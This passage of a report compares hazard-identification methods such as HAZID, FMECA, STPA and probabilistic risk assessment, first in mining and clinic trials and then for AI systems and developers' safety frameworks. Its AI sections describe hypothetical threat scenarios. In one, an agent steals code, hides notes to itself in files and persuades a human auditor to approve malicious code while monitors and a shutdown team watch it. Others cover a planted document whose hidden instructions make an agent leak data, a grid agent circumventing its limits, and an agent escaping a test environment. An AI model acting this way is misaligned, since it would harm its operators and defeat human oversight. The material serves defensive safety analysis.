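Hassall and colleagues held three one-day workshops in 2021, with nine, eight and nine participants from industry. The first covered driverless haul trucks in a surface mine. The second covered an automated longwall, an underground coal face where a machine cuts along the seam beneath movable roof supports. The third covered a remotely operated coal processing plant. Each group tried HAZID, FMECA, SAfER and STPA, in that order. The researchers use "preliminary hazard analysis" as another name for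 HAZID, and their version combined a workshop with a worksheet of events, causes, consequences and ratings.

SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience) focuses on how people make decisions. The team first lists what workers need to notice to know whether the operation is safe, such as whether a truck is in automatic mode. It then considers seven ways of deciding what to do: avoiding or forgetting the task, acting by habit, guessing, copying others, responding to cues, following the procedure and reasoning it out. For each one, the team imagines what someone might plausibly do and what could happen next, then considers whether the design should promote, tolerate or prevent that action. For example, a driver might assume that trucks always follow the existing wheel tracks, and collide with one that takes a new route. Hassall had described SAfER in detail in earlier work, which matters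 because participants rated it the most effective of the four methods.

### The ratings

Participants rated each method from 1 (very hard or very ineffective) to 5 (very easy or very effective). The last column is the average of all answers to the three effectiveness questions.

| Method | Easy to learn | Identifying threats | Judging the size of impacts | Choosing follow-up actions | Overall effectiveness |
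|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 4.00 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.71 | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 4.25 | 3.50 | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 4.13 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 3.83 |

In the survey, SAfER came first for identifying threats and HAZID for judging impacts. Hassall and colleagues reverse these two results in their abstract, where they call HAZID the most useful method for identifying threats and SAfER the most effective for judging impacts.

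The differences are small, and the averages come from only seven to nine respondents at two of the three workshops. The researchers did not collect surveys after the haulage workshop and are not sure why. If participants had marked five of their 24 answers about SAfER one point lower, HAZID would have scored higher for overall effectiveness.

To measure how far participants agreed, Hassall and colleagues used Shannon entropy, which is larger when answers are more spread out. If *p* is the share of people who chose a particular answer, then:

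entropy ratio = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over the five answers) ÷ ln 5

The ratio is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the five answers are equally common. For identifying threats, seven people gave STPA a 4 and one gave it a 5, for a ratio of 0.23. Two people gave HAZID a 3, five gave it a 4 and two gave it a 5, for a ratio of 0.62. The average scores were close, but participants agreed more about STPA.

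The measure does not reflect how far apart the answers are. The ratio is 0.43 whether four people choose 4 and four choose 5, or four choose 1 and four choose 5. The researchers also multiplied each method's ratio for ease of learning by its ratio for effectiveness and called the product "relative consensus", although a lower figure means more agreement. HAZID had the lowest figure, at 0.26, and SAfER the highest, at 0.59.

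Participants probably agreed about HAZID partly because they already knew the method. Most had used HAZID and FMECA before, and about half had formal training in them, whereas nobody had formal training in SAfER or STPA. They described HAZID as familiar and suited to a broad scope, but also as "very subjective" and reliant on past experience. One pointed out that people have little such experience with a new technology.

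### Problems with the design

HAZID always came first, so its effects can't be separated from the effects of the order. By the time a group started STPA at 2:15 p.m., it had spent three hours and 45 minutes applying other methods to the same system. The earlier work could have helped by giving participants plenty of ideas, or hurt because they were tired and had already named the obvious hazards. The researchers could have reduced this problem by changing the order between workshops.

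Groups had 75 minutes for each method, including the introduction. The shortest typical HAZID in 1992 took 36 hours of meetings, about 29 times as long. The short sessions also limited the other methods, and no group completed a SAfER analysis. The trial therefore shows what people think of four methods after trying them briefly, which is useful to a mine manager who has only one day but is weak evidence about a full study.

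HAZID scored lowest for choosing follow-up actions, but that score is particularly hard to interpret. Hassall and colleagues state that the groups did no work on risk controls, so participants were rating HAZID on a step they had skipped. The SAfER worksheet, by contrast, has prompts for design improvements throughout, and the groups filled in many of them.

### What the groups wrote down

The ratings are opinions, but the study's appendices also contain the groups' worksheets. Hassall and colleagues concluded that all four methods identified similar information. The haulage worksheets support this, for example in their entries about a person on foot near a driverless truck.

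| Method | How the accident could happen |
|---|---|
| HAZID | The truck moves off because the person failed to isolate it, the control room misunderstood a message or the parking brake failed |
| FMECA | The person tries to pause the truck but selects the wrong one, or the signal fails |
| SAfER | The person has no working portable emergency stop, or guesses where the protected area ends |
| STPA | The person presses the wrong button, picks the wrong truck or misreads the lights that show its mode |

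The HAZID worksheet includes a parking brake that fails on a slope, which is missing from the STPA worksheet. Only the STPA worksheet includes the problem that the control system tracks the position of a digger's housing but not its bucket, so a truck could enter a loading bay that looks clear on the screen and hit the digger. Advocates of STPA say older methods miss this kind of interaction between parts that are working properly.

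With HAZID, the group took 75 minutes to examine the whole haulage operation in rough terms, listing four unwanted events and 28 causes. With FMECA, it studied one component in detail, a staffed vehicle whose screen shows the driverless trucks. It finished analysing 8 of the vehicle's 14 functions before time ran out, and the emergency stop was among those left unfinished.

However, the worksheets are weak evidence that any method can reveal new hazards, because before each workshop the researchers and participants had written a scope document that included known risk scenarios. Three of the four events on the haulage HAZID worksheet closely match scenarios in that document, which also includes the SAfER worksheet's scenario of a driver who trusts old wheel tracks.

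The longwall group went beyond its scope in one important case. The scope document excluded methane explosions, which are among the deadliest hazards in a coal mine, but the HAZID and FMECA worksheets both include sparks or friction that could ignite gas and kill several people. The SAfER worksheet does not mention gas.

Hassall and colleagues recommend combining methods, starting with a diagram of how people and machines interact, then using HAZID for an existing system or a mixture of STPA and FMECA for a new one, and finishing with a revised form of SAfER. Reserving HAZID for existing systems fits the participants' comments about experience, but the trial did not test the combined sequence.

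### Two workshops at a clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) counted the hazards that two groups identified in a London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin. The drug prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. One group used SWIFT (structured what-if technique), a workshop with prompts and "what if" questions that closely resembles HAZID. The other used a health care version of FMEA. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and the same facilitators led both.

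| | SWIFT | Health care FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly covered by the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Missing from the other list | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of matches differ because one entry could correspond to two on the other list.)

Nobody had a complete list of the service's risks, so each group's results served as a check on the other's. Each group missed more than half of the risks the other found. A two-team estimate put the total at about 190 risks, which would make each list less than 40 per cent complete.

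The overlap was even smaller for the most serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it thought deserved further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk of recording the wrong dose. Yet nine of the ten participants said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Both groups can hardly have been right, which is a good reason to be cautious about the mining study, where participants' opinions are the main measure of success.

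Both groups also missed some hazards. Earlier investigations had found that poor communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, was a central problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Potts and colleagues attribute this to a diagram of the service's tasks that both groups used, which covered only steps under the service's own control. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment but set the subject aside because it did not fit the structure. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the clinics take blood samples. The true number of hazards may therefore be well above 190.

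Potts and colleagues considered SWIFT less effective, partly because they thought its participants had reported no new hazards. But in their own table of answers, all five SWIFT participants said the workshop had identified hazards they were not aware of before. SWIFT also produced about 30 risks an hour, compared with about 13 for FMEA (excluding the lunch break), though the FMEA group spent some of its time rating risks.

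The trial cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the people, because each group used only one method. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups used the same method, FMEA, on the same process and still shared only a small number of risks. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) also compared two hospital teams that each analysed the use of two antibiotics. Potts and colleagues cite it to support their conclusion that such methods cannot be relied on to be comprehensive. A company that replaces HAZID with a more structured method may therefore still get a list that depends heavily on whom it invites.

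### STPA against older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, better separated the effects of the methods from those of the people using them. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). For each task, the students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to write safety requirements, which are rules the software must follow to prevent accidents.

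| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all requirements | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Average share of the types of requirement | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The students wrote the most requirements with STPA, and the differences between methods in number and time were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of correct answers found. They had no independent list of correct answers, so the row shows each method's share of the total that the students produced with all three. These shares add up to 100 per cent, so either no requirement appeared under more than one method or the researchers counted repeated ones separately. If students had found the same requirement with all three methods, a true measure of recall would count it for each method, and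 the shares would add up to more than 100 per cent.

STPA also took longer, so it produced about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA but only about 10 per cent more per minute. Its lead over fault trees was larger, at about 45 per cent more per minute, but an analyst who builds a fault tree starts from one known accident, so the students could be expected to cover fewer types of requirement with that method. Three groups tried each method only once, and the participants had little experience of safety analysis.

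This is reasonable evidence that STPA helps beginners write more software requirements. It doesn't show that STPA is better than HAZID, which the students did not use, or that the extra requirements would prevent serious accidents. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a comparison involving aircraft wheel brakes, in which STPA identified hazards that a standard aviation process had omitted. That was a case study rather than a controlled experiment, and Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, was one of the researchers.

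### Checking against an outside answer

*The evaluation of methods for the prospective patient safety hazard analysis* applies fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP to oxygen therapy on hospital wards and checks the results against data from separate research. The analysis listed 186 hazards, almost all of which could lead to death. Fault trees and FMEA covered the system better than HAZOP and added hazards that were missing from the initial hazard identification. This supports following a first pass with a more detailed method. HAZOP also needed the most adjustment before anyone could use it on a ward, which suggests that a more rigid method is not always more thorough.

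*Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tests Net-HARMS, a newer method for finding risks that emerge across a whole work system. Two groups of participants used it, and the researchers compared their answers with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly better. As in the brainstorming experiments, pooling separate work seems to help. However, two of the researchers wrote the expert analysis, so a participant who found a real hazard missing from it might receive no credit.

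### Why the trials say little about catastrophes

The evidence for using more than one method and more than one team is fairly strong. The clinic groups missed most of each other's findings, and the mining worksheets list different causes for the same accidents. The claim that HAZID is too superficial has less support. No trial compared a full HAZID with a full STPA or HAZOP and counted the serious hazards found with each. The closest is the SWIFT trial, in which a two-hour workshop identified 61 risks and a workshop three times as long identified 72.

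Counts like these also weight every hazard equally, although a team can find most of the hazards and still miss most of the expected harm. Even a count limited to fatal hazards would give a mining accident that kills one person the same weight as a pandemic.

A proper test would need many systems, each with a known catastrophic hazard. Suppose teams find that hazard in half of the systems with HAZID and in 70 per cent with a more detailed method. Researchers would need about 93 systems for each method, or 186 studies in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The mining researchers had three systems. Even a 36-hour HAZID, repeated 93 times, would take 3,348 hours of meetings.

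Researchers could build systems with hidden faults, as in the test suggested for language models. This would be cheaper and would let them vary the method, team and time separately. But they could hide only hazards they had already thought of, so the results might not apply to dangers nobody has imagined yet.

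## Published hazard analyses of AI systems

A team brainstorming the hazards of an AI coding system might list "writes insecure code", "leaks company secrets" and "helps someone build a weapon". Researchers have gone beyond such lists by using an early hazard worksheet, STPA and probabilistic risk assessment. Each produced detail that a plain list would lack, though that detail is not always reliable.

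### The Codex worksheet

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) analysed OpenAI's code-writing model Codex in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They called their approach "reminiscent of a preliminary System Hazard Analysis", and their table has most of the columns of a preliminary hazard analysis worksheet. The system they analysed was the interface through which Codex sent code to users. They considered only code generation, not other uses such as sorting text into categories.

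They tested Codex before rating any hazards, because nobody yet knew how such a model would fail. It could usually handle two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it could not design a program made of several modules. They then looked for hazards from six sources:

- applications, such as health care or safety-critical systems
- alignment, meaning how far the model does what the user intends
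- system design and implementation
- regulation and law
- defence and security
- economic and environmental effects

The ratings combine four levels of severity with five levels of probability, adapted from MIL-STD-882E. Each of the 20 combinations leads to one of four decisions, from "acceptable without review" to stopping operations immediately. Khlaaf and colleagues published three sample rows.

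| Hazard | Initial rating | Proposed controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex gives malicious groups a state's ability to build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E | Limit the number of requests and the generation of helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that contains social bias | 2B | Usage rules, blocked outputs, documentation, better training data | 2C |
| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has one | 2B | Code-checking tools, training against bad suggestions, documentation | 2C |

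A hazard rated 2B is "unacceptable", and the company should stop operations, whereas senior managers may accept one rated 2C. Whether the product can stay in use therefore depends on the controls in the second and third rows. But Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the effect of each control on the ratings was still an open question, so the last column is best read as a set of targets.

In the first row, the probability is already at the lowest level, so the controls instead reduce the severity from catastrophic to the third of the four levels. It is hard to see how limiting requests would make a weapon less deadly. The change also doesn't affect the decision, because 1E and 3E are both "acceptable with management review".

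The top severity category includes death but also "direct harm", which can mean abusive text that makes someone suffer. Read literally, the scale gives one such message the same severity rating as a weapon that kills thousands.

The most useful addition to a plain list of hazards is the reason for each rating, because it lets later readers tell when a rating is out of date. The weapons hazard was rated improbable because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, and the proposed check on the controls was to keep testing what the model could do. Coding models have since gone far beyond those limits, so the rating no longer holds.

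Khlaaf and colleagues published only the most pressing hazards. They did not rank the controls, because the right order would depend on the system and local costs. They also deferred longer projects, such as training classifiers to recognise malicious requests and studying the effects on programmers' jobs.

### From suggestions to actions

Several of the proposed controls relied on programmers reading Codex's suggestions before running them, as they normally did in 2022. For example, the interface could highlight generated code or add a delay between suggestions so that the user would check each one. Khlaaf and colleagues worried that programmers would trust the model too much, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel".

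OpenAI now uses the name Codex for agents that can edit files, run programs and test the results. A delay between suggestions does little if nobody reads each one. The third row of the worksheet would also need to list a more severe effect, because an agent could install its faulty code before anyone saw it. Code-checking tools are still useful, and limits on an agent's activity may matter more than before, since it can repeat a mistake thousands of times in an hour.

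The analysis also has to cover a wider system. Someone analyzing a coding agent needs to know which files, passwords and outside services it can reach, who can interrupt it, and how quickly. STPA starts from these relationships, which are hard to record in a table with one row per hazard.

### Following a late shutdown through STPA

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius analysed a hypothetical agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent can edit the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Two other models check its work, one of them less capable but trusted, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious. A blue team of developers maintains these safeguards and can shut the agent down.

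Mylius took the scenario from a 2025 safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues, which sets out how a company might argue that an AI agent could not do serious harm. The analysis follows the four steps of STPA, starting with the theft of the company's code and ending with a shutdown that comes too late.

The first step is to define the losses and hazards. The loss is the theft of the company's intellectual property, and the hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to someone outside the company. Reversing the hazard gives the system a rule that the agent must not send sensitive data outside the company.

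In **step 2**, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the people, teams and programs involved, with arrows for the commands they give and the feedback they receive. In STPA, commands such as the blue team's order to shut down the agent are "control actions".

**Step 3: find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks four questions about every command.

| Question | Answer for the shutdown order |
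|---|---|
| What if nobody gives it? | The agent sends data outside and the blue team leaves it running |
| What if somebody gives it wrongly? | The blue team shuts the agent down although no data has left |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The blue team delays the shutdown after the agent tries to send data |
| What if it lasts for the wrong time? | The blue team keeps the agent shut down long after solving the problem |

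**Step 4: explain how it could happen.** Suppose the blue team detects an attempted theft while the agent is working on an urgent project. Mylius lists four causal factors for a delay:

- The company's wish for fast research conflicts with its security rules.
- The blue team wrongly believes that it can let the agent finish safely under closer monitoring.
- Security staff lack the authority to overrule the heads of research.
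- Decision-makers underestimate the cost of a theft compared with the cost of a delay.

The agent keeps running and steals the code. The company can now write specific requirements. For instance, the blue team may order a shutdown without approval, and it must practise doing so within a set number of minutes.

### What STPA added to the safety case

A brainstormed list might include "company reacts too slowly" but would probably not connect the delay to a particular team, its lack of authority and the resulting loss. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, but Mylius writes that his analysis made several causal factors explicit and that a safety case covering them would give more assurance.

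Three other examples cover different parts of the system. A bug could stop the agent's memory from resetting, and nobody would notice because nothing checks the reset. The agent could hide notes to itself in small changes to ordinary files. It could also persuade the human auditor to approve malicious code. Persuasion requires an auditor who can be persuaded and a channel for reaching them, so the company could prevent it by closing the channel or having a second auditor check the decision.

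These findings are useful, but they don't show that STPA was needed to reach them. A HAZID leader who used the guideword "deadline" might have found the late shutdown in a few minutes. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might reach similar results, and no second team analyzed the same scenario without STPA.

He also assumed that the company had already listed 18 hazards by modelling possible threats, and he followed one of them in detail. STPA includes a step for naming losses and hazards, but it gives much less guidance on that step than on the later analysis of commands, so analysts could use a HAZID to produce the list of hazards.

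The choice of losses matters even more for catastrophic risk. All six losses in the example belong to the company: intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as damage to national security. If step 1 didn't list mass deaths outside the company as a loss, nothing in the other three steps would direct the analyst to it, however carefully they were followed.

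### Searching an AI system by its aspects

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues tried to widen the search in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely different accidents are and how much harm they would do. An engineer at a nuclear plant can often start from the failure rates of pumps and valves. A large AI model has no such parts, so the framework starts from four kinds of "aspect":

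- capabilities, such as planning or acting without supervision
- domain knowledge, such as biology or cybersecurity
- affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings let it do, such as its access to tools and computing power
- impact domains, where the harm would occur, such as people's health or the food supply

For each of these aspects, assessors hold the others fixed and ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level. For an agent that runs a power grid, for example, they might leave its intelligence unchanged and imagine that it gains access to the circuit breakers of every neighbouring company.

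Wisakanto and colleagues also look separately for harm from competence and harm from incompetence. The grid agent might misread a sensor and disconnect the wrong line, which is incompetence. It might also use its competence to get around the limit on how many lines it can disconnect, because that restores power faster. Ordinary performance tests would be more likely to reveal the first problem. The researchers expect hazards from competence to cause the greater harm, and they want assessors to look for mixtures of the two, such as skilful planning with a poor grasp of side effects.

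Assessors who have time can then examine pairs. The framework's ten groups of aspects make 45 pairs, few enough for a team to discuss each one. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from known or imagined threats instead of checking every possibility. The team would still have to think of the dangerous combination, as it would in a HAZID.

### From an aspect to a harm

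Assessors next write down how an aspect could lead to harm. They can work forwards from the aspect or backwards from a harm they want to avoid. One published example concerns an AI system that looks up information in a store of documents.

| Part of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The system can add outside documents to its own store |
| First hazard | An attacker plants a document that contains hidden instructions |
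| Intermediate step | The system processes and keeps the document |
| How the danger spreads | An agent retrieves the document during a routine query and follows the instructions |
| Final hazard | The agent forwards private data to the attacker |
| Where the harm occurs | People's privacy and security |

A plain list would record only the outcome, "data leak." With the pathway written out, a company can see several ways to interrupt it, such as screening new documents, stopping the agent from following instructions it finds in them, or preventing the agent from sending data outside.

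The framework also lists ways that harm can spread or grow. One is "correlation", in which many users or copies of a system make the same bad decision. This entry would help an assessor notice that copies of the grid agent could disconnect lines on several grids at once.

### Ratings in broad bands

Assessors rate severity on a six-level scale from at least one death to at least 500 million. Most likelihood levels span a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A table assigns a risk level from 0 to 9 to each combination of severity and likelihood.

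This scale handles the invented power grid hazards better than the military matrix, which ranks the electrocution of one repair worker above the continental blackout. On this scale, the electrocution gets a 4 if its probability is above 1 in 10, while the blackout, which would kill ten million people and has a probability just under 1 in a million, gets a 5.

The likelihood scale has a gap, however. The second-lowest level ends at 1 in 100 million, while the lowest, meant for practically impossible events, starts at 1 in a trillion. If a hardware limit made the continental blackout a hundred times less likely, its probability would fall to just under 1 in 100 million, which no level covers. The risk would drop from 5 to 4 if an assessor chose the level above the gap, and to 0 if they chose the level below it.

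To estimate the likelihood of a whole pathway, assessors break it into steps. A simple version is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.1, their product is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, and all three err in the same direction, the true value could be as low as about 1 in 135,000 or as high as about 1 in 185, a 729-fold range.

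For an accident that would kill at least 500 million people, the risk level at those two extremes is 7 and 8, so the company would give the hazard high priority either way. But the small difference in rating could mislead a manager, since the expected deaths range from about 3,700 to 2.7 million.

Wisakanto and colleagues address this partly by having assessors record, for each pathway, their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, an assessor could use that figure as partial evidence for one step and explain how closely the test resembled real use. Someone who disagrees can then challenge that step instead of arguing about the final number.

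Under the framework, assessors who disagree compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion. The final report also gives the highest risk level in each group of aspects. Both rules are meant to prevent underestimation, but neither adds up the risks of separate pathways. Ten pathways that each have a 1 in 2 million chance of causing the same catastrophe would therefore get the same reported risk level as one. A second table counts the pathways at each level, so readers could still see that there are ten.

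### Adapting factory methods

Engineers have also tried to extend methods designed for industrial plant to AI. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), presented at a conference, proposes changes to HAZOP, FMECA and two other techniques. Chambers works for the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which funded the work but has not necessarily adopted it as policy.

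Chambers's example is a small self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. Chambers adds HAZOP guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" (a gradual loss of performance as conditions change). For "misinterpretation", the analyst might ask what happens if the vehicle mistakes a shiny floor for open space. It could hit a person, so the recommendations in the worksheet are to check the sensor data in real time and test the vehicle in a wider range of conditions.

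The FMECA worksheet adds failures such as corrupted training data and deliberate attacks on the sensors. Each failure's priority number is the product of its scores for severity, frequency and detection. An attack on the sensors has the highest severity, 10, but its priority number is 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, the lowest of the four failures. A misreading of the surroundings gets 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. As in the military matrix, a low guess about frequency can put the most severe failure at the bottom of the ranking.

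The most interesting worksheet deals with layers of protection. It starts with a navigation error that would cause a collision about once in ten years, then lists four safeguards and the chance that each fails when needed:

- software that detects unusual behaviour, 1 in 10
- an operator who can take over remotely, 1 in 10
- a separate collision-avoidance system that uses laser sensors, 1 in 100
- an emergency stop button, 1 in 10

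If the safeguards fail independently, the yearly frequency of a collision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million. The target is one in 100,000, so the design seems to have a comfortable margin.

Chambers warns that the detection software may share training data with the vehicle's main AI. If both always fail together, the software adds no protection and the frequency rises to one in 100,000, which equals the target. In the worksheet, the stop button counts as independent because it does not rely on the AI software, but somebody still has to press it. If that person is the same distracted operator who failed to take over remotely, the frequency rises to one in 10,000, ten times the target. Readers could not see this problem in a plain list of the four safeguards, and they can find it in the worksheet only if they question what "independent" means.

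Chambers presents the proposal as a first step that could help companies meet regulators' expectations for simple AI systems. A factory vehicle has a clear purpose and a limited workspace, so a HAZOP team can say what counts as a deviation. For a general-purpose model, the team would first have to choose an application, and its findings might not apply to others.

### Time, skill and the analyst's diagram

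The fuller methods take more work, but perhaps less than their reputation suggests. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and correcting these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although that judgement was made with hindsight. If "part-time" meant half of a 40-hour week, the engineers spent roughly 850 hours between them, compared with 216 to 720 hours of meetings for a six-person offshore HAZID in 1992.

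A company that replaces its model every few months has less time for hazard analysis. Mylius argues that much of an STPA can be reused, because the diagram shows which commands a change affects. If a company gives its agent a new tool, the analyst can add one arrow and repeat the four questions there. This is easier than updating a loose list of hazards, where nobody can easily tell which entries depended on the old design, but it requires someone to keep the diagram up to date.

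Finding people with the right skills may be a greater obstacle. Mylius estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn enough STPA to run a pilot study in a few weeks, but the analyst also needs help from people who know the AI system in detail. Probabilistic risk assessment requires experts in several fields and, ideally, access to the model's inner workings, which outside assessors often lack. Wisakanto and colleagues offer 11 versions of the assessment that vary in depth, and acknowledge that the deeper ones can be too demanding for urgent decisions or small organisations.

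Every method also depends on what the analyst includes at the start. The warfarin clinic's two teams missed communication with family doctors because their shared diagram left it out, and an STPA analysis can miss hazards involving a competitor or a foreign government for the same reason. The examples supplied with the probabilistic framework could also narrow the search. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on them, much as people trusted the shortened fault tree. In their own comparison of assessment methods, they rate probabilistic risk assessment high on seven of nine criteria but low on enforcing objectivity.

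The evidence that these methods work on frontier AI comes mostly from the people who proposed them. Mylius used a hypothetical company, and the probabilistic framework's workbook was still an early version in initial user testing when its developers described it in 2025. Experts who reviewed that framework liked its structure but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors first. Their feedback is useful for the design but doesn't show whether assessors would find more of the serious hazards.

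Mylius proposes a pilot in which one or two analysts apply STPA to a real AI system, compare their findings with the hazards the company already knows about, and record the hours spent. That would be a good start, but the comparison would favour STPA because any method applied second can add to an existing list. In a fairer test, another team would spend the same number of hours extending the list through a HAZID, and engineers would judge both sets of additions without knowing which method produced them.

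## What AI developers do, and what the incidents of 2026 show

Companies that build frontier AI publish safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to find, test for and limit severe risks from their models. These frameworks are the best public evidence of how developers identify hazards, but they are incomplete, because companies write them partly for regulators and may do more in private than they publish.

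### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In the newer document, OpenAI reports using "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks and develop scenarios and threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm and how. The company does not name these processes or explain who takes part, how long they last or what records they produce.

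OpenAI is more specific about whom it listens to. It draws on its own research and, "where appropriate", on academics, independent experts, an industry body and governments. It also says it "may" ask outside experts to help assess risks. Such statements are hard to check, because a company can truthfully report that it consulted experts even if it only sent them a finished list for comment. A documented procedure would include what the company asked the experts, at what stage it asked them and what it did with their answers.

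OpenAI has given a more detailed and checkable account of its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o for several months before its launch. But red-teaming requires a working model, so it happens much later than a HAZID would.

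The Preparedness Framework has clear rules for choosing which dangers to follow most closely. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
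- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

In April 2025, three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI designated another five, including the ability to undermine safeguards, as "Research Categories" for further study. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models for the three tracked categories.

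These criteria are useful for sorting hazards, but somebody has to identify the hazards first. The second criterion also puts a severe hazard in the lower group if nobody has a good test for it yet. A HAZID team would list that hazard anyway and assign somebody to develop a test.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found no systematic method for identifying hazards in the other large developers' 2025 frameworks, which started from different points. Meta began with catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and mapped the ways a model could contribute to them. Google DeepMind looked for paths to severe harm and worked out the minimum capability a model would need to contribute. Anthropic asked its staff to map the most likely and most consequential threat models for each capability threshold.

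All three approaches involve reasoning about causes, which a plain list of hazards lacks. Like fault trees, though, they do little to help find a catastrophe that nobody has named.

Many of the policies' shared commitments concern testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to test models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities and to specify when the tests must happen. Such commitments make a company less likely to overlook a known danger in a new model, but they do much less to help it identify new dangers.

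In a related criticism, Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to its tools, its access and the setting in which people use it. A model that can hack is far more dangerous with an open network connection than without one, but a list organised by capability has no obvious place to record the connection.

### What the EU code asks for

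The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must assess and reduce the risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do it. Under the code's safety and security chapter, identification works roughly like this:

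1. The provider lists risks that its model could create for public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It uses information about the model and similar models, along with sources such as past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts.
2. It examines the nature of each risk, such as how fast the harm would spread, and its sources.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.
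4. It adds four risks that every provider must include: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
5. It develops scenarios for how each of the resulting risks could lead to harm.

Suppose a company plans to test how well an AI agent can hack. In step 2, the company would consider the agent's skill (a capability), its tendency to seek a high score by any means (a propensity), its network connection (an affordance) and the test's overnight schedule (context). The risk fits under both cyber offence and loss of control, so step 4 would put it on the list even if steps 1 to 3 had not. In step 5, the company might write a scenario in which the agent leaves the test environment and attacks someone else's computers.

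The procedure resembles a HAZID in that it begins with a broad search, its types of source can work as guidewords, and its scenarios describe what a HAZID leader draws out by asking "then what happens?" But the code does not require a provider to hold a meeting, appoint a facilitator, include people from different professions or spend a minimum amount of time. A provider could comply with a six-day workshop or a desk study by two people. A HAZID would be a reasonable way to do steps 1 and 5.

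Step 4 works as a short checklist, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the open search. The risk categories in OpenAI's governance framework are exactly the four that the code requires, so readers cannot tell whether the company found no other systemic risks, found some and judged them too small, or barely searched.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that do not sign have the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that they comply. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026, too recently for a meaningful enforcement record. It can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For now, much depends on companies checking themselves. OpenAI, for example, commits to assessing its framework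 at least once a year and writing a plan to correct any departure from the code.

### From a hazard list to a safety case

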